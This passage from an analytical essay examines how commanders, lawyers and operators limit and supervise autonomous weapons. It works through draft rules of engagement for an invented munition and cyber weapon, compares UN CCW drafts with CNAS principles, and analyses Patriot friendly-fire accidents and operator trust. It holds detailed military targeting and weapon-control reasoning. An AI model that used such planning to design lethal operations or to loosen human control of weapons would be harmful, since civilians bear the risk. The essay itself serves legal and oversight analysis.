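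The problem is worse in the hypothetical attack on the radar. Once the cyber weapon is inside a closed network, the planners may be unable to stop it or receive reports from it. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that if the commander then learns it is about to cut off the hospital's power, he may have to warn the enemy that the weapon is there. The warning could save patients, but it would reveal the operation. A commander who would refuse to send it should take that into account before approving the attack.

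They also say that a commander who fails to install an available update may be at fault if it would have helped the weapon distinguish civilian networks from military ones. But a new version may invalidate the old test results, so it is sensible to seek the update quickly and test it before relying on it. They partly accept this, since they want commanders to limit the kinds of update that install automatically.

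Programmers may share liability in exceptional cases where they exercise real control over an operation. Manufacturers and developers normally fall outside command responsibility, though other laws may apply to them. The people who know the software best may therefore be the least liable under command responsibility, so a commander has good reason to demand, before using the weapon, that they disclose known failures.

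### American and British military doctrine

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not announce the change. According to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the document describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The passage is in a chapter about the future, so it isn't evidence that American commanders already use AI this way. A Pentagon official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

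The doctrine keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, timing and effects of attacks in their area, and for compliance with the law of war. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them. The published quotations don't give a commander a way to decide whether a weapon's record in the desert justifies using it in a town. Other parts of the doctrine may do so, but the Pentagon has not released the document, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

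AI could also help commanders avoid mistakes. The doctrine suggests using it to compare information about a target from several sources, and some targeting experts hope software could check targets against public maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Better checks are clearly needed. Weeks before revising the doctrine, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian elementary school beside a naval base. Bloomberg's report did not say that AI had chosen the target. A map check might catch a school at a known address but would do little to distinguish a tractor from a tank in a field.

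According to 2017 British doctrine, quoted by Buchan and Tsagourias, the overall activity of an autonomous unmanned aircraft will be predictable even though its individual actions may not be. A commander who knows a weapon's failure rate is in a similar position. He can estimate how many wrong engagements to expect over many encounters, but he can't use that estimate to guarantee that the weapon won't attack a particular ambulance. The British definition of an autonomous system requires the system to understand higher-level intent, so it may not cover the hypothetical munition, which only searches for vehicles that fit its model.

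The United States is also changing how it supplies these weapons to commanders. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide autonomous systems across the armed forces, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports. Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that by early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it. The command could let soldiers take part in training and testing before their brigade receives a weapon, as Wood recommends. If it mainly delivers finished weapons faster, commanders will have more systems to choose from and less time to learn the conditions in which each one fails.

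## Writing rules of engagement for the operation

Once the brigade commander decides to use the hypothetical munition in the desert, his staff must turn that decision into orders. Soldiers can use common sense where a rule of engagement has a gap, but the munition can follow only the limits set in its software. The staff must therefore work out, for each rule, whether the munition can follow it or a person must.

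### From standing rules to a mission file

Most armed forces have standing rules of engagement that always apply. These cover matters such as self-defence, and they are general because nobody knows what the next operation will be. For each operation, the planning staff and a legal adviser list the extra permissions and restrictions it needs, such as permission to attack enemy vehicles that aren't threatening anyone, or a ban on firing near a dam. The commander sends the request up the chain of command to whoever has the authority to approve, change or refuse it, perhaps a general or, for a sensitive weapon, a minister. American forces call the additions supplemental measures, which can't take away a commander's right and duty to defend the unit. Each lower headquarters may tighten the rules it receives but can't loosen them.

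A request to use an opaque weapon needs more detail than a request to use artillery. If the brigade asks only for "authority to employ autonomous munitions against armour", the general at division can't tell whether the munitions will fly over an empty track or a market square. The request should state the software version, the terrain it was tested on, how many non-targets the munition will probably meet, and how many wrong engagements the commander is willing to risk.

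After approval, staff officers shorten the rules to a card that soldiers can carry, and units practise them on short scenarios, such as a truck that doesn't stop at a barrier. For the munition, a technician also enters the area, times and permitted targets into a mission file. An error of one minute of latitude would move the search area by almost two kilometres, perhaps onto one of the villages beside it. A second person should therefore check the file against the order before launch.

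*Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* compares an autonomous system with a platoon of Marines, since both have some freedom in how they carry out a task within limits set beforehand. Cherry and Johnson, two officers who teach law at the U.S. Naval War College, conclude that existing law and responsible state policy provide enough command and control. The comparison is fair as far as the limits go, but Marines also know the commander's intent, meaning the purpose of the operation, and can act on it when the plan breaks down. If a tank crew climbs out with raised hands, a Marine knows what to do even if his rules of engagement card doesn't mention it. With an autonomous system, the people who write the limits have to foresee such cases.

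### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air-defence units have long used three standard orders to control when crews may fire. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at any aircraft it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

If a crew's radar shows 20 aircraft, of which the crew has identified 12 as friendly and three as hostile, weapons free permits attacks on eight aircraft, weapons tight on three, and weapons hold on none unless one of them attacks or a superior orders the crew to fire. The crew knows equally little about the other five aircraft under all three orders, but the order determines who bears the risk of that ignorance. Weapons free might endanger the passengers of an unidentified airliner, while weapons tight might endanger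 the people the crew is defending.

The same orders can restrict automatic weapons. Robert Work, a former U.S. deputy defense secretary, describes two such weapons in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Patriot and Aegis, which American forces introduced in the 1980s, can select and engage targets by themselves during raids too large for their crews to handle. The crews can also take back control quickly, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. A commander can therefore allow the automatic mode for a few minutes and then withdraw permission by radio.

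Weapons free would be a reckless order for the invented munition, because most unidentified vehicles on a road are civilian. Weapons tight is the obvious choice, but the munition's software can apply it only as a minimum confidence score, and these scores were unreliable on wet farmland. If the munition has no radio link, its order also cannot be changed after launch.

### What each limit is for

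Limits on target type reduce uncertainty about what a weapon will attack, but only as far as its software can recognise the type. According to CNAS, older American autonomous weapons compared each object with a library of approved targets and ignored anything that wasn't in it. One of the safest was CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, and its target limit worked well partly because there was nothing civilian at that depth and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were.

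The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The paper contrasts these with objects that are lawful targets only because of their current use. A civilian bus may become a target while it carries soldiers and is protected again once it goes back to carrying civilians, but it looks the same to a camera in both cases.

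Limiting the area a weapon can search reduces uncertainty about its surroundings. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), an American munition from the years after the 1991 Gulf War, could search 62 square miles (160 square kilometres) for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Work writes that the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions. Shortly before launch, a reconnaissance drone can check five square kilometres much more thoroughly than 160.

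A time limit reduces the number of encounters and gives the commander's information less time to go out of date. The American Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew to where an enemy ship was thought to be, then searched the area that the ship could have reached in the meantime. In half an hour, a ship at 30 knots can travel 28 kilometres in any direction, so the missile might have to search 2,400 square kilometres. If it arrived after fifteen minutes, the area would be a quarter as large.

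The commander can also limit the number of attacks, which is useful because the limit doesn't depend on any estimate of the failure rate. Even if the software attacks everything it sees, it can't make more attacks than the limit allows. However, this doesn't cap the number of victims, since a single attack on a full bus might kill forty people.

Rules about civilian presence also help limit the number of encounters. The staff might forbid a launch when traffic is heavy, but then somebody has to count the vehicles shortly before launch.

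Rules of engagement can require an operator to approve each attack, or let the munition attack unless the operator vetoes it. Either rule helps with doubts about a particular object, provided the operator can see something the software missed. The difference matters most when the operator is busy or loses contact, because without a response the munition attacks only under the veto rule.

The staff must decide whether the munition should continue or break off its attack if the radio link to the operator fails. By jamming the link, an enemy could remove the operator's veto if the munition continues, or stop the attack if it breaks off. For a weapon with opaque software, breaking off is usually better, because the commander loses a munition but nobody is attacked by mistake.

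Conditions for stopping cover problems that nobody predicted. They should be events that a tired operator can recognise without knowing the cause, such as rain, an unexpected dive or the wrong version number on the screen.

### Limits in software and limits for people

The munition's run-time monitor can enforce limits on position and time regardless of the recognition model's output. Target limits are also in the software, but the recognition model itself applies them. If it classifies a tractor as a tank, it will also treat the tractor as a permitted target. The rule "armoured vehicles only" therefore gives a staff officer no extra safeguard against the model's errors.

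People have to observe the limits that depend on facts the munition's sensors can't detect, such as whether farmers have started the harvest or whether another unit has already stopped the enemy column. These rules work best if they name a person and a time. "The duty officer checks the traffic count within ten minutes of launch" is much harder to overlook than "units will consider civilian traffic".

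### Hostile intent and its proxies

Soldiers may usually defend themselves against someone who has not yet fired but shows hostile intent, which American rules define as the threat of an imminent use of force. They judge intent from what the person does, such as raising a weapon or ignoring warnings, and from what they know about the place. A radar measures distance and speed, and a camera records shapes and colours, but no sensor measures intent, so the developers of an automatic weapon must choose something measurable to stand in for it.

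An automatic gun at a checkpoint might be set to fire at any car that crosses a line at more than 50 kilometres an hour. Of 1,000 cars that pass, one might carry a bomb and have a 90% chance of crossing too fast. If 2% of the other drivers also cross too fast, because they are late or haven't seen the sign, the gun will fire at about 20 innocent drivers. Raising the limit to 80 kilometres an hour might reduce that to two, but if it also halved the chance of stopping the bomber, the gun would still fire at about four innocent drivers for every bomber it stopped.

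A rule that uses speed as a proxy for threat does not account for why the driver is going fast. A soldier might notice a woman in labour on the back seat, or see that the driver is looking at his phone, and can shout or fire a warning shot to find out more. A bomber who has learned the rule can also evade it by staying just under the threshold, at 49 kilometres an hour.

People also infer intent from indirect signs and sometimes get it wrong. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. CNAS attributes this to mental overload, as the commanders were dealing with gunboats and aircraft at once near a commercial air route. It suggests that better automatic data processing might have prevented the mistake. Software could have helped by clearly displaying the aircraft's height and route, which is a much easier task than judging what its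 pilot intended.

The drafters can avoid the problem by restricting the munition to tanks and other armoured vehicles of an enemy force that soldiers may lawfully attack whatever those vehicles are doing. The munition then has to recognise only the type of vehicle. However, surrender is also a matter of intent, and a tank may look the same from above whether or not its crew has given up. The drafters could limit attacks to moving vehicles, since a crew that is surrendering will normally stop. Movement is still a proxy for intent, but when it is wrong, the munition will usually fail to attack a stationary enemy tank.

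### Draft rules for the desert

The commander will accept at most 0.1 expected wrong engagements in the operation. The trial's upper limit for wrong engagements is 1% per encounter with a non-target, which allows ten such encounters. The staff had counted 30 civilian vehicles an hour on the track, which would allow a twenty-minute search. New footage from the same day of the week as the operation shows 40 an hour, so they reduce the search to fifteen minutes.

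That is the total for all the munitions. If two of them circled above the same track for fifteen minutes each, they would have about 20 encounters between them, and the upper limit on expected wrong engagements would rise to 0.2.

| Subject | Draft rule for the invented munition | Who or what enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Moving enemy armoured vehicles only, never people | Recognition model, with a separate speed check |
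| Area | A strip of dry desert along the track; turn back 185 metres before the edge | Run-time monitor |
| Duration | Fifteen minutes of search in total; permission ends at 18:00 | Timer in each munition, and the launch officer |
| Number | Two munitions, one in the air at a time | The launch officer, who receives only two |
| Civilians | No launch if a drone has counted more than 15 civilian vehicles in the last quarter of an hour, or any farm machinery | The duty officer |
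| Approval | The battalion commander approves each launch; the operator may veto a dive | Both people, and the radio link |
| Lost link | Break off and come down at a marked empty spot | Run-time monitor |
| Stopping | Rain, decoys, the wrong software version, or a dive at anything except an armoured vehicle | Anyone may stop the operation; only the brigade commander may restart it |

The limit on civilian traffic is higher than ten because traffic is uneven. If vehicles arrive independently and average ten per quarter of an hour, more than ten will arrive in about 40% of those periods, so a limit of ten would often prevent launches on ordinary days. More than 15 will arrive by chance only about one time in 20, so a count that high probably means something has changed. The rules ban launching near farm machinery because testers never tried the munition near any.

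The column might pass at any point in an hour, but the munition has only fifteen minutes to find it. If launched at a random moment, the munition would have about a one-in-four chance of being there when the column passes. The battalion commander should therefore keep it on the ground until the reconnaissance drone reports that the column is approaching.

The limit of two munitions guards against an error in the 1% estimate. Even a decoy that would attract all 25 of the brigade's munitions can cause at most two wrong attacks, and if somebody sees the first munition dive at the wrong object, the other will stay on the ground. The operator's veto should reduce the danger further. If he stopped half of all wrong dives, the limit of 0.1 would fall to 0.05, but nobody has measured how many he would stop, so the staff should not use the veto to justify a longer search.

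### Redrafting the rules for the town

In the town, where no test rules out a wrong engagement in every encounter, a limit of 0.1 expected wrong engagements allows only a tenth of an encounter. With 150 vehicles an hour, that is 2.4 seconds of search. The staff therefore remove the permission to search:

1. The munition may not search for or choose targets in the town.
2. An operator may select one armoured vehicle that he can see on live video and that a second source has confirmed.
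3. The staff estimate the harm to people nearby, and the brigade commander approves each attack.
4. The operator approves the dive. The munition breaks off if it loses the link.
5. The munition breaks off if anything comes between it and the selected vehicle.
6. With its dive disabled, a munition may fly over the town to record what it would have attacked.

A person now identifies the target, but the software still has to follow it. If a bus drives in front of the tank, the munition might start following the bus. The fifth rule is meant to prevent that, but it won't always work, because the software has to detect that something has come between the munition and the tank.

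The recording flights could later justify a looser rule. If they supported a 1% limit for the town, the munition could have ten encounters there, or four minutes of search at 150 vehicles an hour. This would be a new permission, so the brigade would need to send a new request up the chain of command. The four-minute limit would hold only while the town stayed much as it was during the flights, and an enemy who had watched a munition circle for two hours without attacking would have had time to set up decoys.

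### Draft rules for the attack on the radar

The invented cyber operation needs similar limits, but a list of computers takes the place of an area on the map. Its draft rules might be:

1. **Systems.** The weapon may act only on the computer that controls the radar's power supply. It must first check the computer's address, serial number and software version.
2. **Effects.** It may keep that computer shut down for up to thirty minutes. It may not delete data or damage machinery.
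3. **Spread.** It may not copy itself to any computer outside a written list.
4. **Civilians.** The operation may not start unless someone has confirmed within the past week that the hospital has a separate power supply.
5. **Expiry.** Permission ends 14 days after the last full check of the target, and the weapon then deletes itself.
6. **Changes.** Any new system, effect or route needs approval from the officer who approved the original plan.
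7. **Stopping.** The team stops if the target doesn't match its description, if the weapon appears on another network, or if an ally is already working on the same computer.

The first rule guards against wrong intelligence about the computer, and the fourth against harm that spreads through the computer even when it is the correct target. Permission expires quickly because the planners' information soon goes out of date. The chance that all ten of their assumptions hold falls from 60% to 49% in the first month. A weapon that relies on the target computer's clock to delete itself may stay active if the clock is wrong, so it could also count how long it has been running and delete itself when it reaches either limit.

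The team may be unable to reach the weapon inside a closed network, so the code must contain any condition that has to apply after release. If the weapon is an AI agent that can choose a new route, the team can enforce the rule on changes only with a separate barrier that blocks every other address.

Secrecy can leave the lawyer who drafts the rules of engagement with very little information. A small team may know how the weapon works, while she receives only the description "interrupts power to the radar for thirty minutes". If nobody tells her that the weapon copies itself, she may not think of limiting copies. If she doesn't know that it can't receive a recall order, she might also write a rule that the team will recall it if a hospital loses power, and her superiors would then approve a safeguard that doesn't exist.

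The lawyer needs to know whether the weapon copies itself, what it does on a computer that doesn't match the description, whether anyone can stop it, and what it leaves behind. She doesn't need to know which flaw it exploits, and the team can usually answer her questions without revealing it. Somebody outside the team should have clearance to compare the answers with the test records, because the team probably wants to see its weapon used. Staff who draft rules for the munition can put similar questions to a supplier that keeps its model secret.

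### Limits in the UN talks and in CNAS's principles

States have been discussing limits like these under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In 2023 a group of government experts said that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of such weapons' operations and train their operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's later draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was more detailed. It can be compared with the seven principles that Work proposed for the U.S. Department of Defense:

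| Question | GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | CNAS principles, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Where and for how long? | Limits on area and duration | Authorised limits on space and time |
| Which targets? | Limited types, and military objects only | Targets or groups that operators have designated |
| How many attacks? | A limit on autonomous engagements | No separate limit |
| Can people stop it? | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Real-time supervision is optional |
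| Can it change its mission? | No significant change without a person | No separate rule, but it must stay within authorised limits |
| What happens after a mistake? | Investigate incidents that may have broken the law | Investigate the causes of any unintended attack on noncombatants |

The two lists agree on much, including a responsible chain of command and training for the people in it. Work objects to any general requirement that someone be able to supervise a weapon in real time and deactivate it. However, the draft would also accept a weapon that destroys itself after a set time, so the hypothetical munition could comply without a radio link. A more serious weakness in Work's principles is that they don't limit the number of attacks, because such a limit still holds when everyone has misjudged the software.

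Work and the UN draft also treat uncertainty differently. Work wants anyone who authorises or operates a weapon to have "sufficient information" about its performance and surroundings, and says people must take responsibility for the uncertainty if much of it remains. The UN draft would prohibit use if people can't anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". That wording suits opaque weapons because it applies to each use separately. It would probably allow a short search in the desert but forbid one in the town, even though the munition is the same.

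States weakened the text on autonomous weapons before adopting it by consensus in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The ICRC had said in August that those requirements must stay. By then, the proposed restriction to military objectives by nature was gone from the draft. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgment, although the text isn't binding.

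The final text still requires control and human judgment. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair told delegates that its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. That requirement gives a drafter some basis for demanding test results, but less for demanding to see how the software works. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript.

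In the same transcript, the chair said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of objects and let it choose among them, it still counts as autonomous. The desert rules do this by permitting attacks on any moving enemy armoured vehicle in the strip. In the town, an operator chooses the vehicle, but the munition would probably still count as autonomous, because the chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, and an order not to use the autonomous mode doesn't remove that capability.

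The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate binding rules. The parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports. Any one country could have blocked the decision because it needed consensus, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains.

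Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a ban would be hard to apply to the invented munition, which is fairly predictable over dry sand and unpredictable in a town. For now, the brigade's lawyer has to work from existing law, national policy and the conditions in the weapon's approval. She can still use the UN draft as a checklist.

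### Tight rules and speed

The main military objection to tight rules is that they reduce the speed that made the weapon attractive. Work's example is the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. If a person had to approve every attack, the bomb would need 40 operators. CNAS warns that such a requirement might push commanders towards unguided weapons, which could do more harm to civilians. An enemy with looser rules might also attack first.

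Delay is a strong objection to requiring approval for every attack, but most of the limits don't slow an attack down, because the staff set the area, the target types and the number of munitions before launch. Even waiting for approval may matter little if the target is slow. If an operator takes ten seconds to decide about a tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour, the tank travels about 110 metres and the munition can keep it in view. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers seven kilometres in that time, so a ship's defences may have to fire without waiting for approval.

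With the time limit, the munition may stop searching before the enemy column arrives. More testing would allow a longer search. About 3,000 clean encounters would lower the upper limit to 0.1% per encounter, and the munition could then search for 100 encounters, or two and a half hours over the track, at the same risk. At twenty fresh encounters a day, those tests would take about five months, too long for a brigade that expects the column this afternoon.

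Tight rules can also increase the danger to civilians. If the fifteen minutes run out and the column then appears, the commander may have to use artillery, which would hit an expected 0.4 civilian vehicles. Another fifteen minutes of search with the munition would add at most 0.1. The staff should therefore ask division in advance for permission to extend the search once if the column is in sight and artillery is the only other way to stop it. The battalion commander could then extend the search without waiting for an answer from division.

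## Operating and supervising the weapon

When the hypothetical munition flies over the desert track, one operator watches its video and can veto its dive. He has to know which mode it is in and what it will do next, notice when conditions no longer match those of the tests, and decide in time whether to intervene. The testers, lawyers and staff pass on what they have learned to him through a short course, a card and a screen.

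*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes for operating Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air-defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the crew spends long periods watching while nothing happens. In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence asked how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, thinks people are very poor at this kind of supervision and that armies may be unreasonable to expect it of them.

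### Mental models and trust

An operator's mental model is the working idea of a machine's behaviour that he uses to predict what it will do. "It dives on tanks" is a good enough model of the munition in the desert, but it would mislead him on wet farmland. There, he would predict much better with "it dives on tanks, and perhaps on any large vehicle in mud". He can use this second model without understanding neural networks, but someone has to tell him that mud may affect what the munition attacks. He may not even know that the munition uses a learned model. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) warns of "hidden AI", meaning parts of a system that use AI without users or testers knowing, and recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose them.

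Trust is calibrated when an operator relies on a machine as much as its performance in the current conditions warrants. When the munition reported 95% confidence, it was right 95% of the time in the desert but only 60% of the time on wet farmland. An operator who learned to use it in the desert would probably trust it too much on farmland. Automation bias is a common cause of such over-reliance. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of ignoring a machine that is usually right. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, gives an example from the warship *Vincennes*, where an officer who disliked computers reportedly stuck paper notes on his screen instead of using it to display possible threats.

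Trusting the software too much and trusting it too little can both cause harm. Suppose the munition labels 100 objects as armoured vehicles and 90 of them are. An operator who accepts every label allows ten wrong attacks. If he trusts only his own eyes, and they are right 80% of the time, he stops eight of those attacks but also rejects 18 real targets. That is a good exchange over a road with civilian traffic, but rejecting real targets at the same rate could sink a ship under missile attack.

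Operators also trust machines in more than one way. Wood uses research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who separate trust in a machine's performance (that it is capable and reliable) from moral trust (that it is sincere and ethical). Wood points out that a regular army fighting another might find a lethal drone highly trustworthy while peacekeepers find the same drone deeply untrustworthy. An operator who moves from one mission to another may therefore need to change how far they trust the same weapon.

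### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that the missile also wounded 97 people and that nobody fired a Patriot at it. The battery that should have stopped it was switched on and working, but was searching the wrong part of the sky.

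GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains why. Patriot's computer counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would be next, it converted the count into seconds with a decimal part, but its 1970s design could hold only 24 binary digits. The conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth counted. After an hour, or 36,000 tenths, the error was 0.0034 seconds, and it kept growing until somebody restarted the computer.

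The error mattered because of how the radar confirmed a target. After a first sighting, the computer calculated a "range gate", the small region where a Scud ought to appear next, and ignored everything outside it. A wrong time moved the gate:

| Hours since restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
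| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, Patriot's range gate had shifted far enough for the system to lose a Scud. Engineers had designed Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours in one place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army had known about the problem for two weeks. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data that showed the range gate shifting by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time and the system fails at 50%, so the limit is 20 hours. Officials did not calculate this limit because they assumed that no other user ran a Patriot for so long. They released a correction on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't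 say how long that was. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Restarting the computer takes 60 to 90 seconds and sets the clock back to zero. A restart every eight hours would have put the battery out of action about 0.3% of the time. But a crew expecting Scuds will not switch off its radar even for a minute without a good reason, and the warning about "very long" run times was too vague to be one.

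A programmer could read the faulty conversion in this software and calculate its effect to four decimal places, so the software was not opaque in the way a neural network is. The soldiers at Dhahran still could not tell what their weapon would do, because the people who knew had not given them the one number that mattered. The munition's operator would be in much the same position if told only that it was "suitable where agricultural vehicles are rare".

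### A Tornado and an F/A-18 in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down friendly aircraft. Their task was to shoot down ballistic missiles, although crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft in 30 days. About 60 Patriot units were in the field, so they might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if the system made a fatal mistake only once in a million observations, it would make two in two million.

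The first mistake came in the early hours of 23 March, local time, as a British Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, including problems with both software and paperwork.

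Programmers had based the classification rules on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the rules were very broad and a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The aircraft should have identified itself by answering an electronic signal, but its equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had poor information about the air traffic around them.

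The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds for the same engagement. The two accounts may measure from different starting points. If the British figure is right, the crew had some time to wait, and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

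After that, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so the computer could select a target but not attack it.

On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile near Karbala. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," wanting the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode with a target already selected, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. When the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker, it found a U.S. Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriots among his top concerns in his last email home.

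Psychologists call this a mode error, in which someone gives a command that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The safeguard made the error possible by giving "ready" a second meaning, which the officer either didn't know or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers that hindsight. He is probably right about the order to prepare, but the board was asking about the seconds after the launch.

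The official summary differs slightly, saying that operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The accounts may be compatible, because *Machine Failing* describes how Patriot radars that followed the same aircraft from nearby positions could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles. If so, the agreement of the three posts was weak confirmation, because they were using the same kind of equipment and the same error could mislead them all.

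### What the crews had not been told

The Army should not have been surprised by either mistake. According to Hawley, operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Developers had assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but no one had tested whether they could.

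The crews were also out of practice. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined. In Hawley's view, Patriot's reputation after the 1991 war contributed to this by making the Army complacent, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

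The automatic mode was itself poorly suited to the airspace Patriot defends. An engineer told Hawley that its logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot works lower, among airliners and returning bombers. The software was "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly, and the crew could influence it at only a few points.

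Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements, or 18%. *Machine Failing* counts three incidents among 12, because it includes an F-16 pilot who destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. Both rates are far higher than two losses in 41,000 flights because they are shares of engagements, not of all flights. An operator who is about to fire needs the rate per engagement. By Hawley's count, nearly one in five of the objects that had looked hostile enough to attack was friendly, even though the system had correctly ignored almost every aircraft it detected.

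*Machine Failing* blames such mishaps on the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors work through a fixed sequence from requirements to delivery, and soldiers try the product only at the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley agrees but also calls the mishaps "normal accidents", a sociologist's term for failures that become inevitable when a system is complex and its parts affect one another quickly. The Tornado case fits the first explanation better, since most of its eight causes were ordinary, fixable defects, while the ghost track fits the second.

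Hawley writes about only one weapon, and he had a stake in being right because he had warned the Army about that weapon's automatic mode in 1992. Still, a separate board of British officers and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about the crews' training and their trust in the system.

### Training on failures

The obvious remedy is to show operators how the weapon goes wrong. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley's team also tried a new course with soldiers from a working Patriot unit. The course used separate training equipment, expert soldiers as instructors and "deliberate practice" (repeated work on hard cases with feedback). Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports positive results on every criterion. This evidence is encouraging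 but weak, because the article gives no scores and mentions no comparison group.

The unit that field-tested upgraded Patriot software in 2006 completed its scheduled training without reaching the required performance. Hawley reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. By 2017 he thought the Army had accepted that the system is not always right, but had not lengthened the training much.

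Training operators mainly requires time. They need several years of full-time work to become competent, according to Armed Forces Journal, and the Army moves them to other jobs before then. Units adopted the new training equipment more readily than the new teaching method, presumably because they can buy equipment without changing anybody's career.

Failure training can also make operators too distrustful. If a third of the labels in a simulator are wrong, operators will learn to reject labels, and will keep doing so in a desert where almost all of them are right. Instructors can present many failures in a session as long as they also tell the soldiers how rare each one is in use, and run some long sessions with only one or two failures.

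### Whether explanations help

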